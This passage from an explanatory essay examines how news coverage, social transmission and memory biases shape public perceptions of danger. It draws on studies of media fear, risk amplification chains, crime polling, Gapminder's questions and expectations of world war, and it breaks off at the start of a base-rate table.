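Journalists respond to these comparisons by saying that news is supposed to report what is out of the ordinary. FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025) notes that few people care that death rates are the same as yesterday. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, and a newspaper that reported this each morning would soon lose readers. Our World in Data accepts the point and admits that its own coverage isn't proportional to the world's problems either.

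Death tolls are also a poor guide to what people need to know. A murder may call for an arrest, a trial or a change in policing, and the public has an interest in all three. New dangers deserve attention before they have killed many people. *It Takes Two to Tango* cites a study by Bomlitz and Brezis, which found that SARS and bioterrorism killed fewer than a dozen Americans in 2003 but generated over 100,000 media reports. Smoking killed far more Americans, but SARS was a new virus that was killing hundreds of people abroad, and nobody knew how far it would spread.

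The defence that news covers what is rare works well for heart disease but badly for famine. Eisensee and Strömberg's sample contained 102 volcanic disasters and 38 food shortages, so if rarity made news, the food shortages should have been more likely to be covered. Rarity also can't explain why a disaster in Africa needed 45 times as many deaths as a similar one in Europe to get the same coverage. A preference for sudden, nearby disasters with pictures explains these choices better, but it is a weaker reason for ignoring other disasters. Our World in Data's *Not all deaths are equal* (2017) adds that slow disasters leave more time for prevention, so early coverage of them could do more good.

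News coverage also misses new developments that happen slowly. American death rates from heart disease and cancer have fallen a great deal in recent decades, but the decline was too gradual to be the news of any single day. Overdose deaths rose steeply between 1999 and 2016, yet drug overdoses received only a seventh of the coverage that would have matched their share of deaths.

A murder is unusual enough to report, but that doesn't justify leaving out the murder rate. Ritchie suggests that reporters add a sentence on how the rate is changing, which would not make the story any less new.

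The choice of news stories affects even people who never see the news. Eisensee and Strömberg found that the United States was less likely to send relief after disasters that happened during the Olympic Games, when the networks had less time for other stories. A disaster during the Games had to cause three times as many deaths to have the same chance of American relief as one on an ordinary day. The Games don't affect how badly people need help, and the researchers argue that lost coverage is the only plausible explanation.

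## How alarm spreads from news to beliefs and between people

Lopsided news coverage does not necessarily distort people's beliefs. Pachur found that people's estimates of deaths from familiar causes do not reliably follow the coverage. The news could still make people feel that the world is generally dangerous, or make them worry more.

The easiest test is to compare fear among people who see more and less news, but this can't show whether the news caused the fear. Surveys that follow the same people over time at least show which came first. Natural experiments, in which something unrelated to people's fears changes what news they see, provide better evidence. Random assignment is the best way to identify a cause, though most experiments test only a few minutes of reading or viewing.

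### Television and the "mean world"

In the 1970s the communication researcher George Gerbner proposed that television gradually shapes its viewers' picture of society, a process he called cultivation. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*, crime is at least ten times as common in prime-time programmes as in the real world. Gerbner expected heavy viewers to believe in a "mean world", where violence is common and most people can't be trusted.

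Heavy viewers do hold such beliefs slightly more often. Morgan and Shanahan combined 20 years of studies and found an average effect of 0.09. In the latest meta-analysis, which covers 406 samples from the 1970s onward, the average is 0.107 and has changed little over the decades. If this is a simple correlation, viewing accounts for only about 1% of the differences between people's answers (0.107² ≈ 0.011). If viewing and beliefs also both follow a bell curve, about 53% of the heavier-viewing half would have a darker view of society than the typical person, compared with 47% of the lighter-viewing half.

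Even this small link may not be due to television. People who are afraid to go out at night may stay in and watch more television, and people in dangerous neighbourhoods may have good reason to stay in. Doob and Macdonald (1979), in *Television Viewing and Fear of Victimization*, found that heavy viewers were more afraid of crime, but the overall link disappeared when they accounted for the amount of crime in people's neighbourhoods.

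That result concerned people's fear of becoming victims themselves, not their beliefs about society. Someone in a quiet village could learn from television that big cities are violent and feel just as safe at home. Television may have more influence on beliefs about distant places, because viewers can't check those beliefs against what they see around them.

Beliefs about world dangers can also shift with the news. Lauriola, Di Cicco and Savadori (2024), in *Apocalypse now or later?*, report that Italians' perceptions of the risk of nuclear war changed with the amount and emotional tone of news coverage. But journalists and the public may both have been reacting to events in Ukraine.

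### When something else changes what people see

Italy switched to digital television at different times in different regions, which created a natural experiment. The switch drew viewers away from older channels, some of which carried a lot of crime news. *News Media and Crime Perceptions* (Mastrorocco and Minale, 2018) found that people who saw less crime news as a result became less concerned about crime. Viewers did not choose when their region switched, so their existing fears can't explain the result. The study measured concern about crime but not how many crimes people thought took place.

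In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk*, Johnson and Tversky (1983) gave people a short newspaper report of a tragic event and asked them to estimate how common various dangers were. The report raised their estimates for many dangers, including some unrelated to the story. A report of a happy event lowered estimates by a similar amount. The stories apparently affected people's estimates by changing their mood.

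This is compatible with Pachur's finding about how people rank causes of death, because a story that raises every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged. A steady supply of bad news might therefore make the world seem more dangerous in general without making people think that homicide kills more people than diabetes. A brief experiment can't show how long such a mood lasts.

### Coverage of the Boston Marathon bombing

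In April 2013, bombs at the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. Two to four weeks later, Holman, Garfin and Silver surveyed 4,675 American adults for *Media's role in broadcasting acute stress following the Boston Marathon bombings* (2014). They asked how many hours a day people had spent on coverage of the bombing during the first week, and how often they had experienced each of 30 symptoms of acute stress, such as feeling on edge.

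People who reported six or more hours a day of bombing coverage scored about 16 points higher on a stress scale running from 30 to 180 than people who reported less than an hour and a half. People directly exposed to the bombing scored only about 6 points higher than those who were not.

This comparison is less surprising than it sounds, because "direct exposure" included having a friend or relative at the site, and only about 1% of the sample had been at or near the site themselves. In *It matters what you see*, Holman, Garfin and Silver (2024) later wrote that heavy media exposure predicted stress better than being present at the bombing did, but the original result is mostly about people who knew someone there.

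The number of hours is also hard to interpret because the researchers added together time spent on television, radio, print, online news and social media. A person who watched television for three hours while scrolling through a phone counted as having six hours of exposure, and at least one respondent's total came to 33 hours a day.

Most heavy viewers did not suffer badly either. Only 4.5% of the whole sample met the study's criteria for high acute stress, although the odds of meeting them were more than nine times as high for the heaviest media users as for the lightest.

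Distressed people may have sought out more coverage. The result hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for earlier diagnoses of anxiety and depression and for how much television people had watched before the bombing. They still thought coverage and distress most likely increase each other.

A follow-up study supports that view. For *Media exposure to mass violence events can fuel a cycle of distress*, Thompson, Jones and colleagues (2019) surveyed the same panel four times over three years. People who had followed the Boston coverage more closely had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress six months later, and those with more symptoms worried more about future events at the two-year mark. After a gunman killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Florida in 2016, the people who had worried more followed the news more closely and reported more stress.

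The order of events makes this better evidence than a single survey, but lasting differences between people could still explain the link. Someone who has always been anxious might score high at every stage, and adjusting for earlier diagnoses would remove only part of that difference. The overall link was also weak, with a correlation of 0.17 between hours spent on the Boston coverage and worry two years later.

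Some people may seek out frightening material because they are already afraid. When the terrorist group ISIS released videos of beheadings in 2014, Americans who chose to watch them reported more fear of future terrorism and more past experience of violence than those who did not, according to Holman and colleagues. The content of coverage seems to matter as well as the amount. In the Boston sample, people who had often seen bloody images were more afraid of terrorism six months later, even after the researchers accounted for total hours of coverage.

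### How a signal grows or fades

People also hear about dangers from friends, officials and campaigners, any of whom can make a danger seem more or less serious. In 1988 researchers at Clark University and the research group Decision Research proposed the social amplification of risk framework to describe this. They called each person or institution that passes on information an amplification station. According to *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022), a station notices only some of the information it receives, interprets it, draws conclusions based on its values, and then acts or passes the message on.

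Suppose a chemical plant has a small leak that hurts nobody. An inspector writes a cautious report, a newspaper prints the most worrying sentence, and local parents organise a protest. House prices fall and the plant's insurance costs rise. These later effects, known as ripples in the social amplification of risk framework, can do more damage than the leak.

Reactions can also change the danger itself. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism helped make some parents reluctant to vaccinate their children. When fewer children are vaccinated, measles becomes a greater risk, including for other people's children.

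Stations can also weaken a signal. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of the opioid crisis in the United States, where the warning signs grew stronger in the years before 2011 but the public response remained muted, and the crisis was able to grow into a national emergency. After 2011 the media paid more attention, and the public began to ask who was responsible. Researchers who studied the case found the framework useful for organising the history, but they could not use it to judge whether society's response was appropriate, and they found its treatment of economic incentives too limited.

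Some critics say the framework can't be tested, because a strong reaction to a danger counts as amplification and a weak one as attenuation, so any reaction fits the framework. Another objection is that it treats the experts' estimate as the true risk and everyone else's view as a distortion. That assumption is fair for deaths from heart disease, which officials count, but weaker for reactor accidents, where the experts disagreed about how far to trust their model.

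### Availability cascades

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described a more specific process in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). It begins when someone says publicly that a danger is serious. People who know little about it take this as evidence, and some who have doubts keep quiet so as not to seem callous. As more people repeat the claim, examples come to mind more easily and the danger seems more likely, so still more people repeat it. Campaigners, journalists and politicians can start such a cascade deliberately or keep it going.

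People can mistakenly count each repetition of a claim as new evidence. If 50 neighbours have all read the same article, a person who talks to all of them may feel that 50 people have independently reached the same conclusion, even though they all relied on one source.

One of Kuran and Sunstein's main cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around a site where a company had buried about 20,000 tons of chemical waste. In the late 1970s local reporters and residents drew attention to the waste. The government eventually moved hundreds of families away, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to pay for cleaning up such sites. Kuran and Sunstein argued that people were far more alarmed than the evidence of illness from the waste justified.

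Critics of this account reply that chemicals really were leaking out of the site, and that residents had to make decisions before anyone had done good research on their health. Later studies by New York's health department found that former residents' overall cancer rate was about normal, but that children born in the neighbourhood before the evacuation were born prematurely more often than expected.

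A cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one, so people who copied each other's alarm were not necessarily wrong. Cascades are also hard to identify from history, because people may have become alarmed one after another as each saw the same evidence. Experiments can separate copying from responses to shared evidence by controlling what each person hears.

### Messages passed from person to person

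For *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) ran a version of the children's game of telephone, with 15 chains of up to ten people. They chose triclosan as the topic, a controversial antibacterial chemical that almost none of the participants had heard of. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles about it, then discussed it with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on.

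Most of the facts disappeared as people passed them on. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the next conversation and only three reached the end, all distorted. People along the way added seven new pieces, two of which survived. The chains also came to focus on different topics, such as Greenpeace protests in one and breastfeeding in another.

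Negative statements survived better than positive ones. On the researchers' fitted curves, the number of negative statements fell to about 24% of its starting level by the tenth person, while the number of positive statements fell to about 11%. A message that began with equal numbers of each would therefore end with about two negative statements for every positive one.

The change depended on who was speaking. People who considered triclosan more dangerous tended to drop reassuring statements and keep or add alarming ones, while less worried people tended to do the opposite. The link was modest, with a correlation of 0.25. Listeners then moved toward the tone of what they heard, which the researchers modelled as

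new concern = old concern + 0.45 × (negative share of the message − old concern)

Both concern and the negative share run from 0 to 1. If a listener with a concern of 0.4 hears a message in which 80% of the positive and negative statements are negative, their concern would rise to 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.58. They would then pass on a slightly more alarming message than before.

In computer simulations of this process, small biases usually became large after 50 retellings, but they could grow toward either alarm or reassurance. A group that started out unworried made an alarming message more and more reassuring, and a neutral message in a neutral group could drift either way by chance. If people talk mostly to those who share their views, the same news could therefore make one group more frightened and another more complacent.

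The triclosan chains started from unbalanced material. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) classified the statements in the same six articles. They also had 141 people read the articles and write a message about triclosan for someone else. About half had just completed a stressful task, giving a speech and doing mental arithmetic in front of stern interviewers.

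| Statements about triclosan | Original articles | Messages from unstressed people | Messages from stressed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 36% | 43% | 37% |
| Positive | 9% | 13% | 14% |
| Neutral | 55% | 44% | 49% |
| Negative statements per positive one | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The articles contained four negative statements for every positive one, so listeners in the original chains who became worried were partly responding to the articles' own slant. At the first retelling, people mainly dropped neutral statements and did not increase the ratio of negative to positive ones.

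Surprisingly, stress also made people react less to the articles. After reading them, unstressed people became 23 points more concerned on a 100-point scale, compared with 11 points for stressed people. However, the stress came from a task unrelated to triclosan, and Popovic and colleagues warn that people may respond differently when the danger itself frightens them, as in an epidemic.

### Restoring the facts

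In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) had people pass messages along chains with eight positions each. Seven chains were about nuclear energy, which people dread, and seven were about food additives, which people dread less. The first person in each chain read four documents containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements, then wrote a message for the next person.

Messages about nuclear energy became significantly more negative as they passed from person to person along the chain, but messages about food additives did not. Across all positions in the chain, 74% of the positive and negative statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% for food additives. Jagiello and Hills concluded that dread speeds up the spread of alarm, but their test found no significant difference between the two trends. The evidence that people write more negatively about nuclear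 energy overall is stronger than the evidence that this negativity grows faster. People's ratings of the danger rose by about the same amount for both topics.

The researchers also tested whether facts could correct the distortion. They split each chain into two branches at the sixth position. The sixth person in one branch read only the fifth person's message, while the sixth person in the other also read the four original documents.

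Rereading the documents reduced the share of distorted statements from 61% to 20% and brought more new information into the chain. But it did not significantly reduce the negativity of the messages, and those about nuclear energy remained more negative than at the start. People may have used the balanced documents mainly to find better support for the alarming message they had just read.

The experiment had only seven chains on each topic, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement from balanced facts. Prior knowledge seemed to help more. People who said they already knew more about the topic changed their minds less after reading a negative message, though people who know a lot about nuclear energy may differ from others in many ways.

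People sometimes pass on reassurance more readily than alarm. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* describes a game in which players could warn their neighbours of a possible disaster or tell them that they were safe. When a disaster was coming, false reassurance spread further than true warnings in the first round. Warnings spread further in later rounds. Players seem to have learned from experience which messages to pass on, but people would have fewer chances to learn this for rare dangers.

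### Sharing negative news online

On social media, a message can reach thousands of people without passing through a long chain of people. After doctors diagnosed the first Ebola case in the United States in 2014, Twitter posts mentioning the disease rose from about 100 a minute to 6,000, according to a news report that Jagiello and Hills cite. Some posts falsely claimed that Ebola spread through air, water or food.

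People also share news that is more negative overall than what publishers produce. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* examined more than 95,000 articles from four American and British news sites and found that Facebook and Twitter users were 1.91 times as likely to share links to negative articles. This difference isn't directly comparable to the much smaller one in the Upworthy headline experiments, where an extra negative word raised clicks by 2.3%, because the shared articles were about different events. Negative articles may report more important events than positive ones, and people may share them for that reason.

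Some of this sharing may reflect hostility more than fear, since people were especially inclined to share negative political articles about the side they opposed. Whatever the motive, someone who gets most of their news through friends' posts will see more bad news than someone who visits the same newspapers' websites.

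## The belief that the world is getting worse

Most people think the world is becoming more dangerous. In a survey across 30 countries by Ipsos (2026), 81% of adults said it had become more dangerous over the past year, and only 39% thought that more things were getting better than getting worse. In the same survey, 64% expected another major conflict between world powers within 25 years.

### "More dangerous" every year

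Ipsos has asked about danger every year since 2014. For the 2025 edition, it interviewed 23,586 adults, nearly all online (Ipsos, *Maintaining a strong national defense force is seen as key by 83%*, 2025). In 12 of the countries surveyed, including Brazil and Indonesia, respondents were more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. Each country counts equally in the average, so Singapore has as much weight as India.

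The table gives the averages for the 20 countries that took part every year. The data come from Bricker (2024), in *World Affairs*, and Bricker (2025), in *Ipsos World Affairs & Security Report 2025*.

| Year | World became more dangerous | More things getting better than worse |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 83% | not asked |
| 2015 | 84% | not asked |
| 2016 | 84% | not asked |
| 2017 | 81% | 47% |
| 2018 | 75% | 40% |
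| 2019 | 81% | 41% |
| 2020 | 82% | 41% |
| 2021 | 82% | 44% |
| 2022 | 86% | 41% |
| 2023 | 84% | 42% |
| 2024 | 80% | 36% |
| 2025 | 79% | 33% |

The 30-country average for "more dangerous" was 80% in both 2024 and 2025, so the 81% of 2026 is hardly a change.

People's answers change with events, but only a little. The highest figure came in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but it was only four points above the year before. Ipsos' *Global citizens achieve near consensus* (2023) notes that the 2023 interviews ended on 6 October, the day before the war between Israel and Hamas began. By the next survey, that war had lasted almost a year, and the share of people who thought the world had become more dangerous had fallen by four points. Ipsos' *Worry About Possible World War III Drops as Regional Conflicts Rage On* (2024) suggests that people get used to abnormal times.

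Someone who agreed with the statement every year would believe that the world had become more dangerous 13 times in a row. That is possible, and armed conflict did increase in 2025. But the share who agree has never fallen below 75%, so it is not much use for identifying which years were worse. Answers to questions about how safe people feel now, rather than how things have changed, seem to vary more with events. According to the Lowy Institute's *2026 Report* (2026), 91% of Australians felt safe about world events in 2005, 50% in the pandemic year of 2020, 70% a year later and 47% in 2026, though the institute changed how it interviewed people during that period.

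Answers to the two Ipsos questions reflect more than general pessimism. Between 2022 and 2025, fewer people said that the world had become more dangerous, but fewer also said that things were getting better. In 2025 the Japanese were among the least likely to see growing danger (71%) and the least likely of all to see improvement (16%).

### Americans and crime

The belief that the world is getting worse is too broad to check against a single record. Beliefs about crime in the United States are easier to check, because there are decades of polls and two sets of statistics. The polling company Gallup asks Americans whether there is more or less crime in the country than a year ago. The FBI counts crimes that police record, while the National Crime Victimization Survey asks about 240,000 people a year what has happened to them, whether or not they told the police. The survey leaves out murder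 because murder victims can't be interviewed, as the crime analyst Jeff Asher points out in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* (2026).

Between 1993 and 2022, the US violent crime rate fell by 49% in the FBI's figures and by 71% in the victim survey, according to Pew Research Center's *What the data says about crime in the U.S.* (2024). Yet in 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, at least 60% of Americans said crime had risen over the past year. *Americans' views on crime often diverge from actual crime trends, report says* (2026) puts the average from 2005 to 2024 at about 69%, although crime fell in most of those years.

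People did notice some changes. Murders rose by nearly 30% in 2020, and in the next few years the share of Americans who thought crime was rising returned to levels last seen in the 1990s. Public concern also followed large changes in homicide more closely than changes in overall crime, according to the 2026 report.

Recently, beliefs have moved toward the records. The share of Americans who thought crime had risen fell from 78% in 2022 to 64% in 2024 and 49% in 2025. In 2026 it was 46%, the lowest since 2001 (Asher, *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality*, 2026). Crime had fallen sharply in 2025. In the victim survey, serious violence fell from 9.9 to 7.4 incidents per 1,000 people and property crime fell by 19%, although total violence, which includes simple assault, did not change significantly (EconoTimes, *U.S. Serious Violent Victimization Rate Fell 25% in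 2025*, 2026). The size of the fall is less certain than usual because the survey switched fully to a redesigned questionnaire that year (Newsroom America, *Justice Department Releases First Victimization Estimates From Redesigned National Crime Victimization Survey*, 2026).

Politics, rather than awareness of the improvement, explains much of the change in Americans' views of crime. Between 2024 and 2026, after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president, the share of Republicans who thought crime was rising fell from 90% to 35%. Among Democrats it rose from 29% to 45%, even though crime was falling unusually fast. The Marshall Project (2025) describes the same reversal under earlier presidents. Many people seem to answer questions about crime partly according to their view of the government.

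People who say crime is rising may also be thinking of crimes other than burglary or assault. Gallup doesn't define "crime" for them. Its *Crime in U.S. Seen as Less Serious for Second Straight Year* (2025) reports that 69% of Americans worried about identity theft and only 22% about murder. Someone who thinks of online scams could believe that crime is rising without being wrong about burglary or assault. But this can't explain the answers from the 1990s, when few Americans were online.

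### Gapminder's questions

Gapminder, a Swedish foundation, tests what people know about global trends. In 2017 it put 12 questions about the state of the world, and one about climate change, to nearly 12,000 people in 14 countries. Hans Rosling, Ola Rosling and Anna Rosling Rönnlund describe the results in *Factfulness* (2018). Each question had three possible answers, so a person guessing at random would get four of the 12 right on average. Respondents averaged about two. When asked whether the share of people in extreme poverty had almost doubled, stayed about the same or almost halved in 20 years, only 7% correctly answered that it had almost halved.

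People scored below chance because they leaned toward the gloomier options. If they had only lacked information, they would have guessed and answered about a third of the questions correctly.

The choice of questions affects how far that result applies. The correct answer to most of them was the most optimistic one, so someone who always chose that answer could have scored almost full marks. The question about endangered animals covered tigers, giant pandas and black rhinos, which are famous species with well-funded protection, rather than wildlife in general. In *The One-Sided Worldview of Hans Rosling*, Christian Berggren (2018) objected that *Factfulness* charts many bad things in decline and good things on the rise, but no bad things on the rise. Gapminder also looks for questions that most people get wrong, because its purpose is to correct misconceptions, so low scores on them are a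 poor measure of how much people know about the world in general.

However, Gapminder's choice of questions can't create a wrong belief, and 93% of respondents answered incorrectly about one of the largest changes of their lifetimes. Respondents were not wrong about every bad trend, since 86% knew that climate experts expect the world to get warmer.

### Bad memories fade

In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) studied the belief that people are less kind and honest than they used to be. They collected 177 survey questions that pollsters had asked Americans about this between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of them, most people said that morality had declined. The researchers also looked at questions about the present, such as whether people had been treated with respect the day before. Over 4 million people had answered these at different times since 1965, and the answers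 barely changed over that period.

To explain the illusion, they combined two known biases. People hear more about bad behaviour than good, especially from the news, and the feelings attached to bad memories fade faster than those attached to good ones. *Life Is Pleasant—and Memory Helps to Keep It That Way!* (Walker, Skowronski and Thompson, 2003) reviews the evidence on memory. In diary studies, people recorded events and how they felt about them, then rated their feelings again months or years later. Unpleasant feelings had usually weakened more than pleasant ones.

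A simple model shows how these biases can create a decline where there is none. Suppose that the number of good and bad events people hear about each year stays constant. Then

apparent decline = bad events × share of bad forgotten − good events × share of good forgotten

In an example with invented numbers, people forget half of the bad events and a fifth of the good ones. If the news brings them ten bad events and five good ones a year about strangers, the apparent decline is the forgotten bad events minus the forgotten good ones, or 10 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.2 = 4. Among friends, where they might see three bad events and 12 good ones, it is 3 × 0.5 − 12 × 0.2 = −0.9, a slight improvement. The theory does predict this contrast between strangers and friends.

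Mastroianni and Gilbert tested that prediction and another. People did not see the same decline among those they knew personally, and they saw little or no decline in the decades before their birth, which they could not remember. Neither widening definitions nor optimism about oneself predicts that the perceived decline would begin around the time a person is born.

These tests support the explanation without proving it, because people may be loyal to their friends, and someone who knows nothing about the 1930s may give every year the same rating. The flat trend is also open to doubt, because people may judge respect by the standards of their own time. If manners and expectations fell together, the answers would stay the same. Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues (2022) looked at behaviour instead. They combined 511 American experiments from 1956 to 2017 in which strangers could cooperate or act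 selfishly, and found that cooperation had risen slightly.

### Definitions widen

Standards can also rise, which would hide an improvement. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. The share of blue dots stayed at about half for one group and gradually fell to 6% for the other. The second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer or paid them to be consistent.

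The same thing happened with more serious judgements. When threatening faces became rare, people started to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the harmless ones.

In everyday life, this effect may lead people who no longer see fistfights to count shouting as violence. But by itself it would mostly make a shrinking problem seem unchanged. People would think violence was growing only if they widened their definition by more than enough to offset the fall.

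The theory also implies that the public should underestimate a growing problem, since people's idea of "blue" narrowed when the researchers increased the share of blue dots. Perceptions should shift less when a problem is firmly defined. People can stretch "crime" or "danger" much more easily than "murder", which may be one reason why Americans' concern follows homicide better than crime as a whole.

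Judging coloured dots for an hour is very different from judging social change over decades, and corrections seem to affect the results. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that when people learned after each answer whether they had been right, they tended to miss rare targets instead of seeing too many. Few people get such prompt corrections to their views about society.

### My life is fine, but the world is not

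Ipsos (2026) surveyed nearly 30,000 people in 38 markets about the year ahead. Only 25% were optimistic about the world and 36% about their country, but 55% were optimistic about themselves and their families.

Crime shows a similar gap. In 2025, 49% of Americans thought crime was rising nationally, while 30% thought it was rising in their area. Worldwide, a record 73% of adults felt safe walking alone at night near home in 2024, according to Diplomatic Courier's *More People Feel Safe Even as Global Conflicts Rise*. That same year, 80% of Ipsos's respondents said the world had become more dangerous.

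One explanation is that people are too optimistic about themselves. Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, asked 258 students how their chances of 42 events compared with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience good events, such as owning a home, and less likely to experience bad ones. Harris and Hahn (2011) replied that such answers can be accurate. If 5% of students will develop a disease and everyone knows who they are, the other 95% are right to say that their risk is below average.

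A different explanation is that people know their own lives at first hand and the country mostly through the news. Asking people about their friends can help distinguish this from optimism about oneself. People who are optimistic only about themselves should expect a better future for themselves than for friends they know equally well, but if the news is responsible, they should be about as hopeful for their friends. Optimism about oneself doesn't depend on memory or on a belief that the past was better, so it can also produce a gap between what people expect next year for themselves and for the country.

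However, the share of Americans who were positive about their own lives fell from 73% to 57% between 2024 and 2026.

### When things really are getting worse

A particular decline can be real even when these mechanisms are at work. Americans who said in 2020 that murder was rising were right, and so was anyone who said that extreme poverty was increasing. The World Bank estimated that the pandemic pushed about 70 million more people into extreme poverty that year.

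Crime records sometimes disagree. In 2022, 78% of Americans said that crime had gone up. The FBI first reported that violent crime had fallen by about 2% that year, but in the National Crime Victimization Survey, the rate of violent crime rose from 16.5 to 23.5 per 1,000 people. Commentators who relied on the FBI figures could easily have dismissed the public's answer as too pessimistic.

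## Expectations of war compared with the record of wars

Unlike polls about crime, polls about war are mostly about the future, so the answers can be checked only against how often such wars have happened before.

### What people expect

In the POLITICO Poll of February 2026, 46% of Americans expected a third world war within five years and 25% did not, according to *US, UK, French citizens see World War III coming* by the Russian state news agency TASS. The American share was up from 38% a year earlier, and the British share rose from 30% to 43%. But support for larger military budgets in the five countries surveyed weakened when the question mentioned tax rises, borrowing or cuts to other services, according to Politis' *Western Publics Fear Global War Within Five Years*.

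Emerson College Polling, another American pollster, got higher figures. In March 2025, 55% of voters expected a world war within four years (*55% of Voters Expect World War Within the Next Four Years*). A year later, weeks after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, the share was 63%, Van Wassbergen reported in *Nearly 2 in 3 Americans see next world war on horizon*.

Emerson's figures were 17 points above the POLITICO Poll's in both years, even though Emerson asked about a shorter period, four years rather than five. Emerson surveyed likely voters and counted people who thought a war only "somewhat" likely, which may explain part of the difference. The gap between the two pollsters was about twice the eight-point rise that each recorded.

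In the 2026 United Nations survey of people from governments, businesses, universities and other organisations, 36% expected a large-scale war to affect a significant share of humanity within a year, and 76% within seven years (allAfrica, *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk*, 2026, reprinted from the UN's news service). The survey ran from 19 February to 24 April, mostly after the attack on Iran (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN survey shows rising fears of major war*, 2026). These answers are not necessarily forecasts of a world war, because a distant war could affect a significant share of humanity by sharply raising the price of food or fuel.

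The UN article also overstates the change in opinion when it says large-scale war felt like "a distant hypothetical" to experts two years earlier. In the United Nations survey of 2024, war ranked tenth of 28 risks in importance, and 34% of respondents thought it would do widespread harm between 2025 and 2031. War rose 16 places by 2026, but that was in the ranking of how soon people expected each risk, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

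| Survey in 2026 | People asked | Event | Time allowed | Share expecting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLITICO Poll | Americans | World war | 5 years | 46% |
| POLITICO Poll | Britons | World war | 5 years | 43% |
| Emerson | American likely voters | World war | 4 years | 63% |
| Ipsos | Adults in 30 countries | Major conflict between world powers | 25 years | 64% |
| United Nations | Officials and specialists | Large-scale war with wide effects | 1 year | 36% |
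| United Nations | Officials and specialists | Large-scale war with wide effects | 7 years | 76% |

People don't seem to adjust their answers much for the length of the period they are asked about. If the yearly risk is constant, a person who gives a world war a 46% chance within five years should give it about a 95% chance within 25 years. Yet the Ipsos figure for 25 years is almost the same as the Emerson figure for four years. This is weak evidence, because the two surveys covered different countries and described the war differently. But many respondents may be expressing how threatening the world seems now.

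News reports and summaries also blur the difference between "likely" and "possible". TASS writes that people considered a world war possible, and Ipsos says both that 64% expect a conflict and that 64% expect "the possibility" of one. Someone who puts the chance at 5% could agree that a war is possible.

### The record for 2025

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counted 65 conflicts involving at least one government in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023, and 13 of the 65 killed at least 1,000 people in battle (UCDP, 2026).

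NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026) lists eight conflicts. Russia fought Ukraine, Pakistan fought both India and Afghanistan, and Thailand fought Cambodia. Israel fought Iran, Syria and Yemen, and the United States and Britain fought the Houthis in Yemen. The largest, the war in Ukraine, killed at least 94,700 people, about 62% of the world's battle deaths.

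The number of conflicts can also rise without war spreading to new countries, because one country can have several conflicts. The 65 conflicts took place in 35 countries, with five each in Myanmar and Israel, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO).

Reports differ on how many people died. Uppsala University gives about 244,600, which PRIO's news release rounds to 245,000, but the web page for PRIO's *Conflict Trends* gives more than 255,000. All three figures come from UCDP data. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, breaks the total down into about 153,000 deaths in conflicts involving governments, 14,500 in fighting between other groups, such as drug cartels, and 76,500 in attacks on civilians. These add up to 244,000, so the 255,000 figure is probably a mistake.

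DW reports that 2025 was the third deadliest year since 1989 in the same data, behind 1994 and 2021. NPR incorrectly described the 2025 death toll as the highest since 1994, since the toll in 2021 was higher.

Estimates differ on whether 2025 was deadlier than 2024. In the UCDP data, deaths rose by about 30%, from 187,000. But *Global trends in armed conflict*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that deaths fell by about 4%, from 249,000 to 238,000. SIPRI also counts six conflicts between states, compared with UCDP's eight. It includes one between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo that is not on UCDP's list, and leaves out Israel's conflicts with Syria and Yemen and the fighting between the Houthis and the United States and Britain.

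With a world population of about 8.2 billion, 244,600 deaths is 3 per 100,000 people. The disputed totals of 238,000 and 255,000 give similar rates, 2.9 and 3.1. The rate is about a third of the American homicide rate in the 1970s, but it is a world average, and most countries were at peace while a few suffered terribly. It also leaves out people who died of hunger or disease because of a war.

### How often large wars have happened

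The relevant base rate for judging an expectation of world war is how often very large wars have begun, rather than the level of conflict in a year like 2025. That rate depends on what counts as very large.

In the 1940s the English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed a model in which new wars begin at random at a constant average rate, and their sizes follow a fixed pattern, with small wars common and huge ones rare. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested this model on the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that killed at least 1,000 people in battle. Both parts of the model fitted well. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the sizes ranged from 1,000 battle deaths to 16.6 million in the Second World War.

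Clauset used the fitted model to estimate a 43% chance per century of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War. If the risk is constant, this is about 0.56% a year, and the earlier multi-year formula gives about 3% over five years and 13% over 25.

Wars between great powers have been more frequent, at about two per century over the past few centuries. That rate implies a 2% chance of such a war in a given year, 10% over five years and 40% over 25. The table also includes two broader classes of war from Clauset's data.

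| Reference class | Average frequency | Chance in 5 years | Chance in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
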